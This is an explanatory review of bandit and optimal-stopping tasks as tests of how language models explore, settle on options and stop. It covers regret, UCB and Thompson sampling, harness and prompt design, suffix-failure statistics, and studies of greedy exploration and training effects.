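# Multi-armed bandit and stopping tasks as tests of sequential decisions in language models

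## What bandit and stopping tasks are

In a multi-armed bandit task, a player chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown payoffs, seeing the result of each choice before making the next, for a fixed number of rounds. In a stopping task, the player also decides when to end the game. Both tasks come from statistics. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces one standard bandit method to a 1933 proposal for dividing effort between two treatments in clinical trials. Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces stopping problems to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on analysing data that arrive one observation at a time. Researchers now give both tasks to language models to see how a model explores, when it settles on an option, and whether it stops when stopping is the better choice.

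### The bandit and its regret

Bandit tasks are named after the slot machine, nicknamed the "one-armed bandit" because it takes its players' money. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Each machine is called an arm, and each play is called a pull.

The simplest version is the stochastic Bernoulli bandit, which Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave to language models in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the rules. There are K arms and T rounds, and the player knows both numbers. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Arm a gives a reward of 1 with probability $\mu_a$, its mean reward, and 0 otherwise. The player does not know these probabilities, which stay the same throughout,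 and each reward is drawn independently. One run through all T rounds is an episode, and T is its horizon.

The game is hard because the payoffs are hidden. A player who has only pulled arm 1 cannot tell whether arm 2 is better, and testing arm 2 uses up a round that the player might have won with arm 1. Pulling an arm to learn about it is called exploration, and pulling the arm that looks best so far is called exploitation. Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest possible setting for this trade-off, because the problem involves nothing else.

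The usual measure of play is regret: the expected reward of always pulling the best arm, minus the expected reward of the pulls the player made. If $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm pulled in round t, then

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

Suppose arm A gives one point with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.4, and a player with three rounds pulls B, A, B. Pulling A every time would earn 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points on average, while the player's choices earn 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.5 on average. The regret is the difference, 0.6, whether the player wins all three rounds or none, because the formula uses the arms' means instead of the actual payoffs. This takes much of the luck out of the score, but only someone who knows the true means, normally the experimenter, can compute it.

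A player stuck on arm B adds 0.3 to its regret every round, reaching 30 after a hundred rounds. Good methods do much better than this as the game lengthens, but they still incur some regret. Slivkins proves that for every method there is some set of arms on which expected regret is at least of the order of √(KT). Experimenters therefore compare a language model with a good algorithm as well as with perfect play.

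### Four rules for choosing an arm

Four algorithms are common baselines, and an example from Russo and colleagues shows how they differ. A player has pulled arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400, and arm 3 five times with two. The table gives the probability that each algorithm pulls each arm next.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes / pulls so far | 600 / 1,000 | 400 / 1,000 | 2 / 5 |
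| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |

The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the best estimate so far and never tries another just to learn more about it, so the player can get stuck on a worse arm. For example, a greedy player might face three arms that win with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and start with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If the first two pulls are on the worst arm and both win, its estimate rises above 0.5 while the others stay at 0.5, and the player keeps pulling the 0.7 arm indefinitely.

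Epsilon-greedy follows the greedy rule in most rounds but, with a small probability ε, pulls an arm at random. These random pulls eventually let it recover from a bad start, but many are wasted. After a thousand pulls, arm 2 is almost certainly not the best, yet it still gets as many random pulls as arm 3, about which the player knows almost nothing.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, scores each arm by its average so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest score. A common margin is $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times that arm has been pulled, so the margin shrinks as n grows. In the example, arm 1 scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and arm 3 scores 0.40 + 1.74 = 2.14. If arm 3 kept paying 40% of the time, UCB would pull it about 140 more times before going back to arm 1.

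Thompson sampling starts with a probability distribution over each arm's true rate and updates it after every payoff. In each round it draws one rate from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The chance that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the arm is the best one. For arm 3, this is 18%.

None of these rules contains a way to end the game. They choose among arms until the rounds run out.

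### Deciding when to stop

Optimal stopping theory studies when to stop observing and take a reward. In Ferguson's formulation, a player watches a sequence of random quantities and knows their probability distribution. After each one, the player can stop and take a reward that depends on what has appeared so far, or go on to the next. The player wants the stopping rule with the highest expected reward.

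The most famous optimal stopping problem is the secretary problem. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) calls it "the prototypical optimal stopping problem". An employer interviews n applicants one at a time in random order. The employer can rank the applicants seen so far but must accept or reject each one immediately, and cannot go back to a rejected applicant. The employer wins only by hiring the best of the n. With many applicants, the best rule is to reject the first 1/e of them, about 37%, and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of those. An employer who follows this rule wins about 37% of the time.

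For smaller numbers, Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Secretary problem* gives an exact expression to maximise, which is the chance of winning after letting p applicants go by:

$$\frac{p}{n}\sum_{k=p}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

With five applicants, this comes to 0.42 for p = 1, 0.43 for p = 2 and 0.35 for p = 3, so the employer should pass over the first two.

In the secretary problem, the only risk in seeing another candidate is losing the current one. In most real searches, each look also takes money, time or effort. The standard example is a house seller who receives one offer a day, pays $c$ for each day of waiting, and has no deadline. Ferguson's chapter *Applications. Markov Models* solves this problem by letting $V^*$ be what the best rule earns on average from the start. A seller who turns down an offer is back at the start, because that offer is gone and the cost of seeing it is already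 paid. So $V^*$ is also the value of continuing, and the seller should take the first offer of at least $V^*$.

If every offer between 0 and 1 is equally likely and c is no more than 1/2, the solution is $V^* = 1 - \sqrt{2c}$. A cost of 0.02 per look gives a threshold of 0.8. One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. Accepted offers average 0.90, so the average net payoff is 0.80, which matches the threshold. A cost of 0.08 lowers the threshold to 0.6.

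In general, a player should stop when the reward for stopping is higher than the continuation value, which is the expected total reward from making one more choice now and choosing optimally afterwards. The money a seller has already spent on waiting is a sunk cost, which no decision can recover, and it is not part of the formula. A seller who has waited thirty days should hold out for the same 0.8 as one who put the house up for sale this morning.

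### Leaving an arm and leaving the task

In a standard bandit, a player can give up on an arm but cannot leave the task. The task runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the player must pull an arm in every round. Every arm stays available, so a player who stops pulling arm B can return to it in any later round. Leaving the task would require a stop action, an explicit choice that ends the episode, and a standard bandit doesn't have one. Bandits therefore "do not offer a direct way to study persistence and quitting", as Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues write in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*.

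They were concerned with people, but the point applies at least as strongly to language models, whose bandit scores would be easy to overinterpret. Persistence means carrying on with a task when stopping is possible, and the term describes behaviour without implying a motive. A model that pulls the same losing arm for fifty rounds may well be perseverating, which means repeating a choice after the evidence has turned against it. It is not persisting with the task, because the rules required fifty pulls, whichever arms it chose. Switching promptly away from a bad arm also reveals little about quitting. A model could drop every bad arm promptly and still keep playing a game in which all the arms lose money.

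Some bandit variants are closer to stopping tasks. Slivkins describes "sleeping" and "mortal" bandits, in which the environment removes arms temporarily or permanently and the player cannot control this. Sukhov and colleagues built a pursue-or-quit task in which the player can never return to an abandoned arm, but the player then gets a new arm and has the same number of pulls left.

The closest link between the two decisions is the one-armed bandit problem. A doctor has $n$ patients to treat in turn, an old treatment with a known cure rate $p_0$, and a new one with an unknown rate. Ferguson reports a 1956 result by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin that if the old treatment is ever the best choice for a patient, it remains the best choice for all later patients. The doctor therefore has no reason to switch back, so switching to the old treatment amounts to stopping. Switching after $k$ patients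 yields the cures so far plus an expected $(n-k)p_0$ from the rest. The second term serves as an outside option, which is what a player receives for stopping. If the doctor switches after 8 of 20 patients, with 3 cures so far and a known rate of 0.5, the outside option is worth 12 × 0.5 = 6 cures, for an expected total of 9.

Mathematically, then, a safe arm can stand in for an option to stop. Whether it can do so in a behavioural experiment is less clear. A model that settles on the safe arm still chooses an arm in every remaining round, and its choices do not show whether it would have ended the episode if the prompt had let it.

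### Why researchers give these games to language models

The practice goes back to psychology. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, described a two-armed bandit in text to OpenAI's GPT-3, added each choice and payoff to the prompt, and compared the model's play with that of people. Games are a useful addition to written puzzles because a model's training text may include a famous puzzle and its answer. GPT-3 solved one classic card problem but failed when the experimenters changed the order of the cards. A model can't have memorized the answer to a bandit with freshly drawn payoffs, although its training text may include descriptions of UCB.

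The bigger attraction is that the experimenter can work out what the player should have done. When a software agent spends six hours on a bug, it is often hard to say when it should have given up. A game with specified payoffs and probabilities has a best policy that can be computed, such as the seller's threshold of 0.8. Departures from that policy can then be classified as over-persistence, which is continuing when stopping has the higher expected value, or premature stopping, which is stopping when continuing has the higher expected value.

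Bandit tasks also leave out much that could make the results harder to interpret. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) notes that bandits rely on immediate feedback, while fuller models of decision-making involve long chains of states. If a model plays badly, the cause is probably not a failure of long-range planning, because the task requires hardly any. This simplicity is also an obvious reason to doubt that the results carry over to real work.

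Repeating a bandit task costs less than recruiting people or rerunning a long software project. A program can replay the same arms with new random draws, but the budget limits the number of repetitions because, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out, every round of every repetition takes a separate query to the model.

Language models can be compared with a large amount of human data on these tasks. *Centaur* (2024) converts human experiments into text, including 138,875 choices by 221 people in the horizon task, a two-armed bandit with four forced choices followed by either one or six free ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares models from the Qwen3 and Llama families with human choices in that task and several other bandits, including one with four arms whose payoffs drift. For stopping, Goldstein and colleagues collected 48,336 games from 6,537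 players of a secretary problem that showed actual values instead of ranks. They found that players came close to the best possible win rate after a few games.

Researchers can compare a model's choices with human choices or with the best policy, and a model can do well on one comparison but not the other. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared five language models with human participants and with the algorithms UCB and epsilon-greedy on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks pay better than others over time. All five language models outscored the people, but when the researchers fitted a standard learning model to the choices, the language models showed higher learning rates and less randomness than the people.

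## Running a bandit test on a language model

A language model reads and returns text, so a program called the harness turns the bandit into a written exchange. It writes the prompts, reads the replies, draws the payoffs and ends the run. The design by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is a good one to follow from start to finish because they printed their prompts in full and several later teams have built on it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all models from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method.

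### One round of the game

The harness first gives the model its instructions. In the basic version, they describe the model as being in a room with five buttons (blue, green, red, yellow and purple), each with a fixed but unknown average payoff. They also give the number of rounds and the goal, which is to maximise total reward.

The prompt then lists the results of earlier rounds. In the third round, for example, it might show that the blue button paid 1 and the green button paid 0. It ends with a question about which button the model will press and a reminder to put one colour between a pair of answer tags.

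The harness extracts the colour from between the tags. If the model has answered "red", the harness draws red's payoff, adds it to the history and sends the model a new prompt.

The model has no memory between rounds, so its only information about the game so far is what the harness has written into the prompt. *TextBandit* (2025), a similar test with slot machines, also rebuilds the prompt at every step, listing each past win and loss in words. Small changes to the prompt's wording can therefore change the result.

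### Five choices in writing the prompt

Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five things about the prompt, with two options for each.

| Choice | Basic version | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Pressing buttons | Showing advertisements to website visitors |
| Framing | Neutral | Hints that the model should explore |
| History | Raw list of every round | Number of pulls and average reward for each arm |
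| Answer | One arm | A probability for each arm |
| Reasoning | Answer only | Reasoning step by step before the answer |

The researchers had a reason to think each alternative might help. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose content, so the advertising scenario might prompt the model to use them. A summary saves the model from doing arithmetic. Asking for probabilities could help a model that can work out a good mixture of arms but can't pick at random from it, because the harness then makes the draw.

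Five two-way choices give 2⁵ = 32 prompts. The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable word. The researchers ran the 16 single-arm prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and the 16 probability prompts only at 0, for 48 configurations.

The test used two sets of arms. The hard set had five arms, one paying out with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4, a gap of 0.2. The easy set had four arms, one at 0.75 and the rest at 0.25, a gap of 0.5. Telling the arms apart takes more pulls when the gap is smaller.

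Each run in the main experiments lasted 100 rounds, and most configurations got 10 or 20 runs with new payoffs. GPT-3.5 required about 200,000 queries (48 configurations × 2 sets of arms × 20 runs × 100 rounds). GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much, so the researchers tested only ten representative configurations in the main test, with ten runs each, and cut some of the side experiments to three runs. The GPT-4 experiments still took about 50,000 queries.

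When each prompt includes the raw history, the cost of a game grows faster than its number of rounds, because providers charge by the amount of text. The prompt for round 100 lists 99 earlier rounds, and a 100-round run sends the model 4,950 lines of history in total. A 500-round run is five times as long but sends 124,750 lines, about 25 times as many. Providers also charge for any reasoning the model writes.

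### Why total reward was too noisy

The number of points won is the obvious score, but it is a noisy way to compare similar methods. On the hard arms, a player who always pulls the best arm wins 60 points in 100 rounds on average, and one who never pulls it wins 40. The methods being compared differed by much less than those 20 points, and luck in the payoffs alone gives a single run's total a standard deviation of about 5 points.

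In the main test, the median run with the basic GPT-4 prompt won about 53 points, compared with about 49 for Thompson sampling. But in five of its ten runs, GPT-4 never pulled the best arm in the second half of the game. In other runs, it found the best arm early and stayed on it, collecting points while Thompson sampling was still trying the alternatives. Over 100 rounds, a lucky early choice can earn as many points as careful exploration. In a longer test of 500 rounds, the basic prompt fell well behind.

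More runs and longer games would reduce the problem, but they require more computation. A less demanding improvement is to give every player the same schedule of payoffs. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this within each matched run in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, running a four-deck gambling task 18 times per configuration.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead looked for signs of bad exploration that show up early, and settled on two statistics.

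Suffix-failure frequency detects players who give up on the best arm. A run has a suffix failure from round t if the player never pulls the best arm from that round to the end. The statistic is the share of the N runs in which this happens:

$$\text{SuffFailFreq}(t)=\frac{\text{runs with no pull of the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T}{N}$$

The main results use t = T/2. A player gets no new evidence about an arm it has stopped pulling, so it is unlikely to correct the mistake in a longer game.

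The least-played-arm statistic detects the opposite fault, which is sampling every arm and never settling. For each run, the experimenter finds the share of rounds that went to the least-played arm, averages these shares over all the runs, and multiplies by the number of arms:

$$K\cdot\text{MinFrac}=K\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a\frac{n_{a,i}}{T}$$

Here $n_{a,i}$ is the number of times the player pulled arm a in run i. A value of 1 means even play, and 0 means that every run left at least one arm unpulled. A good player's value falls as the game goes on. The researchers call it a uniform-like failure when the value stays well above those for UCB and Thompson sampling.

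Here is an invented example with three arms, ten rounds and four runs. Arm A is the best.

| Run | Choices | Suffix failure from round 5? | Share of least-played arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C A A A A A A A | No | 0.1 |
| 2 | A B B B B B B B B B | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | B A C A C B A C B A | No | 0.3 |
| 4 | C C B C C C C C C C | Yes | 0 |

Two of the four runs fail, so the suffix-failure frequency is 0.5. The least-played arm's average share is 0.1, which multiplied by three arms gives a least-played-arm statistic of 0.3. Run 3 has no suffix failure but scores 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, because it spreads its pulls almost evenly and spends six of its ten rounds on worse arms. The average of 0.3 doesn't show this, so it helps to look at individual runs as well.

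### The one configuration that worked

The table gives some of the GPT-4 results on the hard arms after 100 rounds. Each GPT-4 row comes from ten runs and each algorithm's row from a thousand. The last column is the share of rounds in which the player pulled an arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Player | Suffix-failure frequency | K × least-played share | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
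| Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| UCB | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Greedy | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Basic prompt with summarised history | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, with a reminder to reason | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

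The basic prompt failed in half of these runs, and in over 60% of the 20 runs in the 500-round test. Asking for probabilities removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then spread its choices too evenly across the arms. Only the GPT-4 configuration in the last row avoided both faults, and no configuration of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 did. Most GPT-4 configurations had no suffix failures on the easy arms, but those results are weak evidence about exploration because the greedy rule also does well there.

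The successful prompt used the buttons scenario at temperature 0 and told GPT-4 that it was a bandit algorithm. It gave a summarised history and asked for step-by-step reasoning both in the instructions and in a reminder at the end of each round's message. The researchers added the reminder because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning without it. The same prompt without the reminder failed in three out of ten runs.

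Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence that a configuration works, because one that fails a quarter of the time would still have no failures in ten runs about 6% of the time. The researchers therefore tested the successful configuration again in 40 runs of 200 rounds and found suffix failures in 3% of them. A version that used the raw history instead of the summary failed in 12% of runs.

This repeat makes the success much more believable, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary. The difference is about five failed runs with the raw history against one with the summary, and the median run with the raw history won slightly more points.

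The finding that only one configuration succeeded also depends on which prompts the researchers tried. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that another team later got GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same hard arms. That team's prompt asked for probabilities and reasoning, and its harness reweighted the past payoffs before showing them to the models. When the team removed the reweighting, the models failed again.

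### What a summary does for the model

With a raw history, the model has to count how often it pressed each button and how often each one gave a reward before it can compare them. The harness does this counting when the prompt contains a summary, which might list 12 presses of blue with an average reward of 0.58.

In a bandit with fixed payoff rates and rewards of 0 or 1, these counts and averages contain everything in the record that matters for the next choice. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives a general test of whether a way of writing the history is "sufficient". It is sufficient if the best possible player who sees only that version can match, in the long run, the average regret of the best player who sees the full record.

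A good score with a summary shows that the model can choose well from counts and averages, but not that it could have worked them out from the full record. The summary also removes the order of events. The model can't tell which button it pressed last or which payoffs are recent, so the experimenter can't find out whether it repeats its last choice or overreacts to the latest result. This is a serious problem for a study of perseveration, and it would be better to run both formats.

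A summary does not always help either. In the table above, adding one to the basic prompt made GPT-4 almost perfectly greedy, and the model failed in six of ten runs.

Nie and colleagues compared the formats across 16 bandit tasks by win rate, the percentage of pairwise comparisons in which a model's total reward was significantly higher than the other's. Summaries raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate from 45.5% to 60.0% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 9B's from 10.5% to 5.3%. The UCB algorithm's win rate was 90.6%.

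They then had the harness calculate the two parts of each arm's UCB score, the average and the margin for uncertainty. The model only had to add the two numbers for each arm and choose the arm with the largest total, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than with the plain summary, at 59.6%. At least for that model, counting and averaging can't have been the only obstacle.

Some tasks have no simple summary. In a contextual bandit, the best arm depends on the situation, as when a website recommends films to different users. A film's average rating does little to predict whether the next user will like it, so Nie and colleagues left the summary condition out of their film task.

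### Faults that pass for behaviour

A harness records a list of choices, and several things can shape that list besides how well the model uses evidence.

A bandit test needs a rule for replies that the harness cannot read. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, ran 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. They let the model return a single token, X or Y, and scored anything else as a failure with zero reward, so a formatting error counted as a loss.

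In a game where X gave a point 75% of the time and Y 25%, Gemini 2.5 won 74 points at temperature 0 but only 50 at temperature 2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid replies, which made up about 2% of the total. But losing two rounds in a hundred can directly lose at most two points, so most of the drop probably has another cause, such as more random choices between X and Y. A safer approach is to save every raw reply, retry unreadable ones a fixed number of times, and report invalid replies separately.

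Temperature can produce or remove an apparent failure to explore. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a similar bandit with 500 rounds and 20 runs per setting. The suffix-failure frequency was 90% at temperature 0, 85% at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 1.5. The model also produced more invalid actions at 1.5. A researcher who tested only one of these temperatures could conclude either that the model almost never explores or that it never abandons the best arm.

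A player who chose arms at random would almost never have a suffix failure, so the absence of suffix failures does not prove good exploration. Testing for good exploration therefore also requires the least-played-arm statistic.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied buttons the model picks, and every later prompt in that run then contains a different history.

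Experimenters cannot change the temperature on some newer models. The documentation for LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from different companies, lists Claude Fable 5.1 as rejecting any temperature other than the default. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the same restriction for GPT-5 mini.

According to Anthropic's migration guide, developers also cannot turn off reasoning on Claude Fable 5.1, so the answer-only prompts of 2024 have no exact equivalent on that model. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests a lower effort setting instead, but that leaves reasoning on.

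The labels on the arms can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, used three arms that each gave a fixed payoff, so one pull of each was enough to find the best. They scaled regret so that always pulling the best arm scored 0 and always pulling the worst scored 1. In a clothing recommendation game, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.00 when the best arm was labelled "Highest" and 1.00 when the worst arm was. With random strings such as "f4tjo5" as labels, Qwen3-32B scored about 0.16, close to the UCB algorithm's 0.15. Each condition had only ten runs, but a difference spanning the whole scale is unlikely to be due to chance.

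Position has a similar effect. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost always chose X in the first round. When both options paid 25% of the time, DeepSeek at temperature 0 chose one option in at least 80% of rounds in 97% of runs. This did not lower its expected reward, since the options were equally good.

The bias is harder to spot when one option is better. In that version of the game, the better option was always X, so a model that merely favoured X would have looked like a fast learner. Changing the positions between runs prevents this. Austin and colleagues shuffled the order of the arms for every run, and Ho and colleagues rotated which two of their four decks were good.

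Finally, a raw record grows with every round, so the harness may drop the oldest entries to limit the prompt's length. Suppose it keeps only the last 50 rounds, and the model pressed the green button four times in the first ten rounds and won nothing. By round 61, the harness has deleted those presses from the prompt. If the model now presses green again, it will wrongly appear to have ignored its own experience.

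## What bandit tests show about exploring and repeating a choice

The GPT-4 experiments showed that a model often gives up on the best arm, but they didn't show why. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test several explanations. A model might try too few arms, copy the choices it sees in its own history, or work out the right arm and then pull another. It might also learn which arm is good and keep pulling it after the payoffs change.

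### Trying too few arms

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used the coloured-buttons scenario with 10 or 20 arms and ran 64 different bandits for 50 rounds each. They measured coverage, the share of arms that a model pulls at least once.

With 10 arms and step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without the reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. In the 10-arm game, the models stopped trying new arms after about ten of the 50 rounds. By then, they had settled on whichever arm had given the best rewards, as the greedy rule does.

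If the untried arms are a random selection, a model that tries 65% of the arms never tries the best one in 35% of games, however carefully it compares the arms it has tried.

The 20-arm result is weaker evidence because, as Schmied and colleagues acknowledge, 50 rounds are too few for that many arms. The two larger models had lower regret than UCB in this test, but UCB starts by pulling every arm once, which uses 20 of the 50 rounds and leaves little time to benefit from that exploration.

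A model may also repeat an arm because its name appears many times in the prompt. To test this, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that began with random choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model picked the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when that arm gave low rewards. The largest model picked it 14% of the time.

They call this frequency bias and suspect it comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. The most natural continuation of a long column of "blue" is another "blue". In an ordinary game with a raw history, this bias could reinforce itself, since each repeated choice adds another copy to the next prompt. The artificial histories are useful because they let the experimenter control how often an arm appears separately from how much reward it gives.

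### Working out the best arm without pulling it

Perhaps the models explore badly because they don't know how to explore well. Schmied and colleagues tested this by asking the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and then act on the scores. The model identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of rounds. But when its calculation was correct, it pulled that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pulled the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts the second figure at 64%.)

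Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. By their definitions, the best arm overall can differ from the best familiar arm only when the model has not tried it. So the gap seems to be the same reluctance to try new arms, even after the model has correctly calculated that it should try one, rather than a general failure to act on a conclusion.

The 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB when the harness made sure every arm was tried once at the start. That also supports this reading, since the model could choose well among arms it had seen.

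### What training changes

Practice might help a model that knows the algorithm but doesn't follow it. Schmied and colleagues had models play many bandits and used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning and choices that led to high rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, regret had fallen for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. The smaller model's coverage rose by 12% after an initial fall.

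Training also reduced frequency bias. When the history repeated an arm no more than ten times, the smaller model chose the most frequent arm 35% of the time, down from 70% before training. The bias remained strong after long streaks.

Giving the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new arm raised coverage from 50% to 70%. Written reasoning also mattered, since a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that used it.

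Lower regret does not necessarily mean better exploration, though. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four methods to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds. One method taught the model to imitate worked UCB calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model either for the payoffs it won, for choosing arms with low regret, or for making the same choice as UCB.

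They then tested each model on 64 games of 300 rounds, giving it a summary of each arm's pulls and average payoff. The table shows the larger model's results on the kind of bandit it had trained on. Suffix failures are counted from the halfway point.

| Player | Average reward per round | Pulls of the best arm | Games with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
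| Trained to imitate UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded for low regret | 1.01 | 81.1% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

All four kinds of training raised the average reward but also introduced suffix failures, which the untrained model did not have. The counts are small, so the difference between six failures and UCB's three could easily be luck. The rise from zero is harder to attribute to luck because it occurred under all four kinds of training.

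The trained models also either pulled the best arm almost every time in a game or hardly pulled it at all. Averaging over games hides this split. The greedy rule abandons the best arm in a quarter of its games and still earns slightly more than Thompson sampling, which never abandons it.

Chen and colleagues found a likely mechanism in the written reasoning of the model that they had rewarded for matching UCB. In 98% of its answers, the model used a formula that resembled UCB's but had a different margin for uncertainty. If $n$ is the number of times an arm has been pulled, $t$ is the round and $C$ is a constant, the two margins are

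$$\text{UCB: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Learned: } C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n+1)}{n}}$$

An arm's UCB margin grows while the arm goes unpulled, so the player eventually returns to it. The learned margin depends only on the arm's own pulls, so it does not change during that time. For an arm with two pulls and C = 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the UCB margin is 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, while the learned margin is 0.37 at both. With the learned margin, a good arm that starts with two bad payoffs may therefore never be pulled again.

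Chen and colleagues think the model learned this shortcut because UCB itself becomes nearly greedy late in a game, so most of the reward for matching UCB goes to greedy choices and little to the rarer exploratory ones.

Not all models are greedy. The untrained Qwen model chose the arm with the best average in only 65% of rounds, had no suffix failures, and lost points by spreading its pulls too widely. Gemma 2 and GPT-4 with its basic prompt mostly explored too little.

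### Separating exploration from exploitation

An ordinary bandit task tests exploration and exploitation together, but Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested them separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*

In the exploitation test, the model saw a finished record of payoffs from five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did badly, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Difficulty working out the averages may explain some of the older failures, but it is no longer an obstacle for a model like GPT-5-mini.

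GPT-5.2 still struggled with harder versions of the task. In one, each arm's payoff depended on two numbers shown on a screen, and the model had to choose an arm for a new pair of numbers. It did worse than linear regression, a statistical method that fits a straight-line formula to past data. That comparison favoured regression because the payoffs followed a straight-line formula. But regression also did better than GPT-5.2 in a text-based version where the payoffs did not follow such a formula. Regression chose correctly about 70% of the time in that version.

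These results probably understate what a GPT-5 agent could do, because Harris and Slivkins gave only the older GPT-4 models a tool for running code. GPT-4 with the tool outperformed GPT-5.2 on the first version. The tool also raised the cost of that experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the time from under five minutes to more than six hours.

In tests of exploration, models drew up a shortlist from a huge set of options, and the UCB algorithm then chose from the shortlist for 1,000 rounds. In a film task with 1,682 titles, a ten-film shortlist from Mistral 7B earned 735 points on average and one from Qwen 2.5 earned 672, compared with 570 for ten random films.

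This is consistent with the finding that models explore too little. Mistral could use what it knew about films to suggest promising ones, but UCB made every decision about whether to give up a safe payoff to try an unfamiliar option.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated gathering evidence from earning rewards. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others 50%. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, which earn nothing and serve only to gather evidence, and then has to name the 90% button. In each round, the game hides up to three of the buttons.

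The best possible player succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished the experiment succeeded in about 61%, and so did GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. To find out why the other players fell short of the best possible player, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each would have succeeded with the same presses but a final answer that made the best use of the evidence. The gap between that rate and 67.8% is due to poor presses, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual success rate is due to poor use of the evidence.

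Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but no model matched people at gathering it. For one configuration, the difference in gathering could be due to chance.

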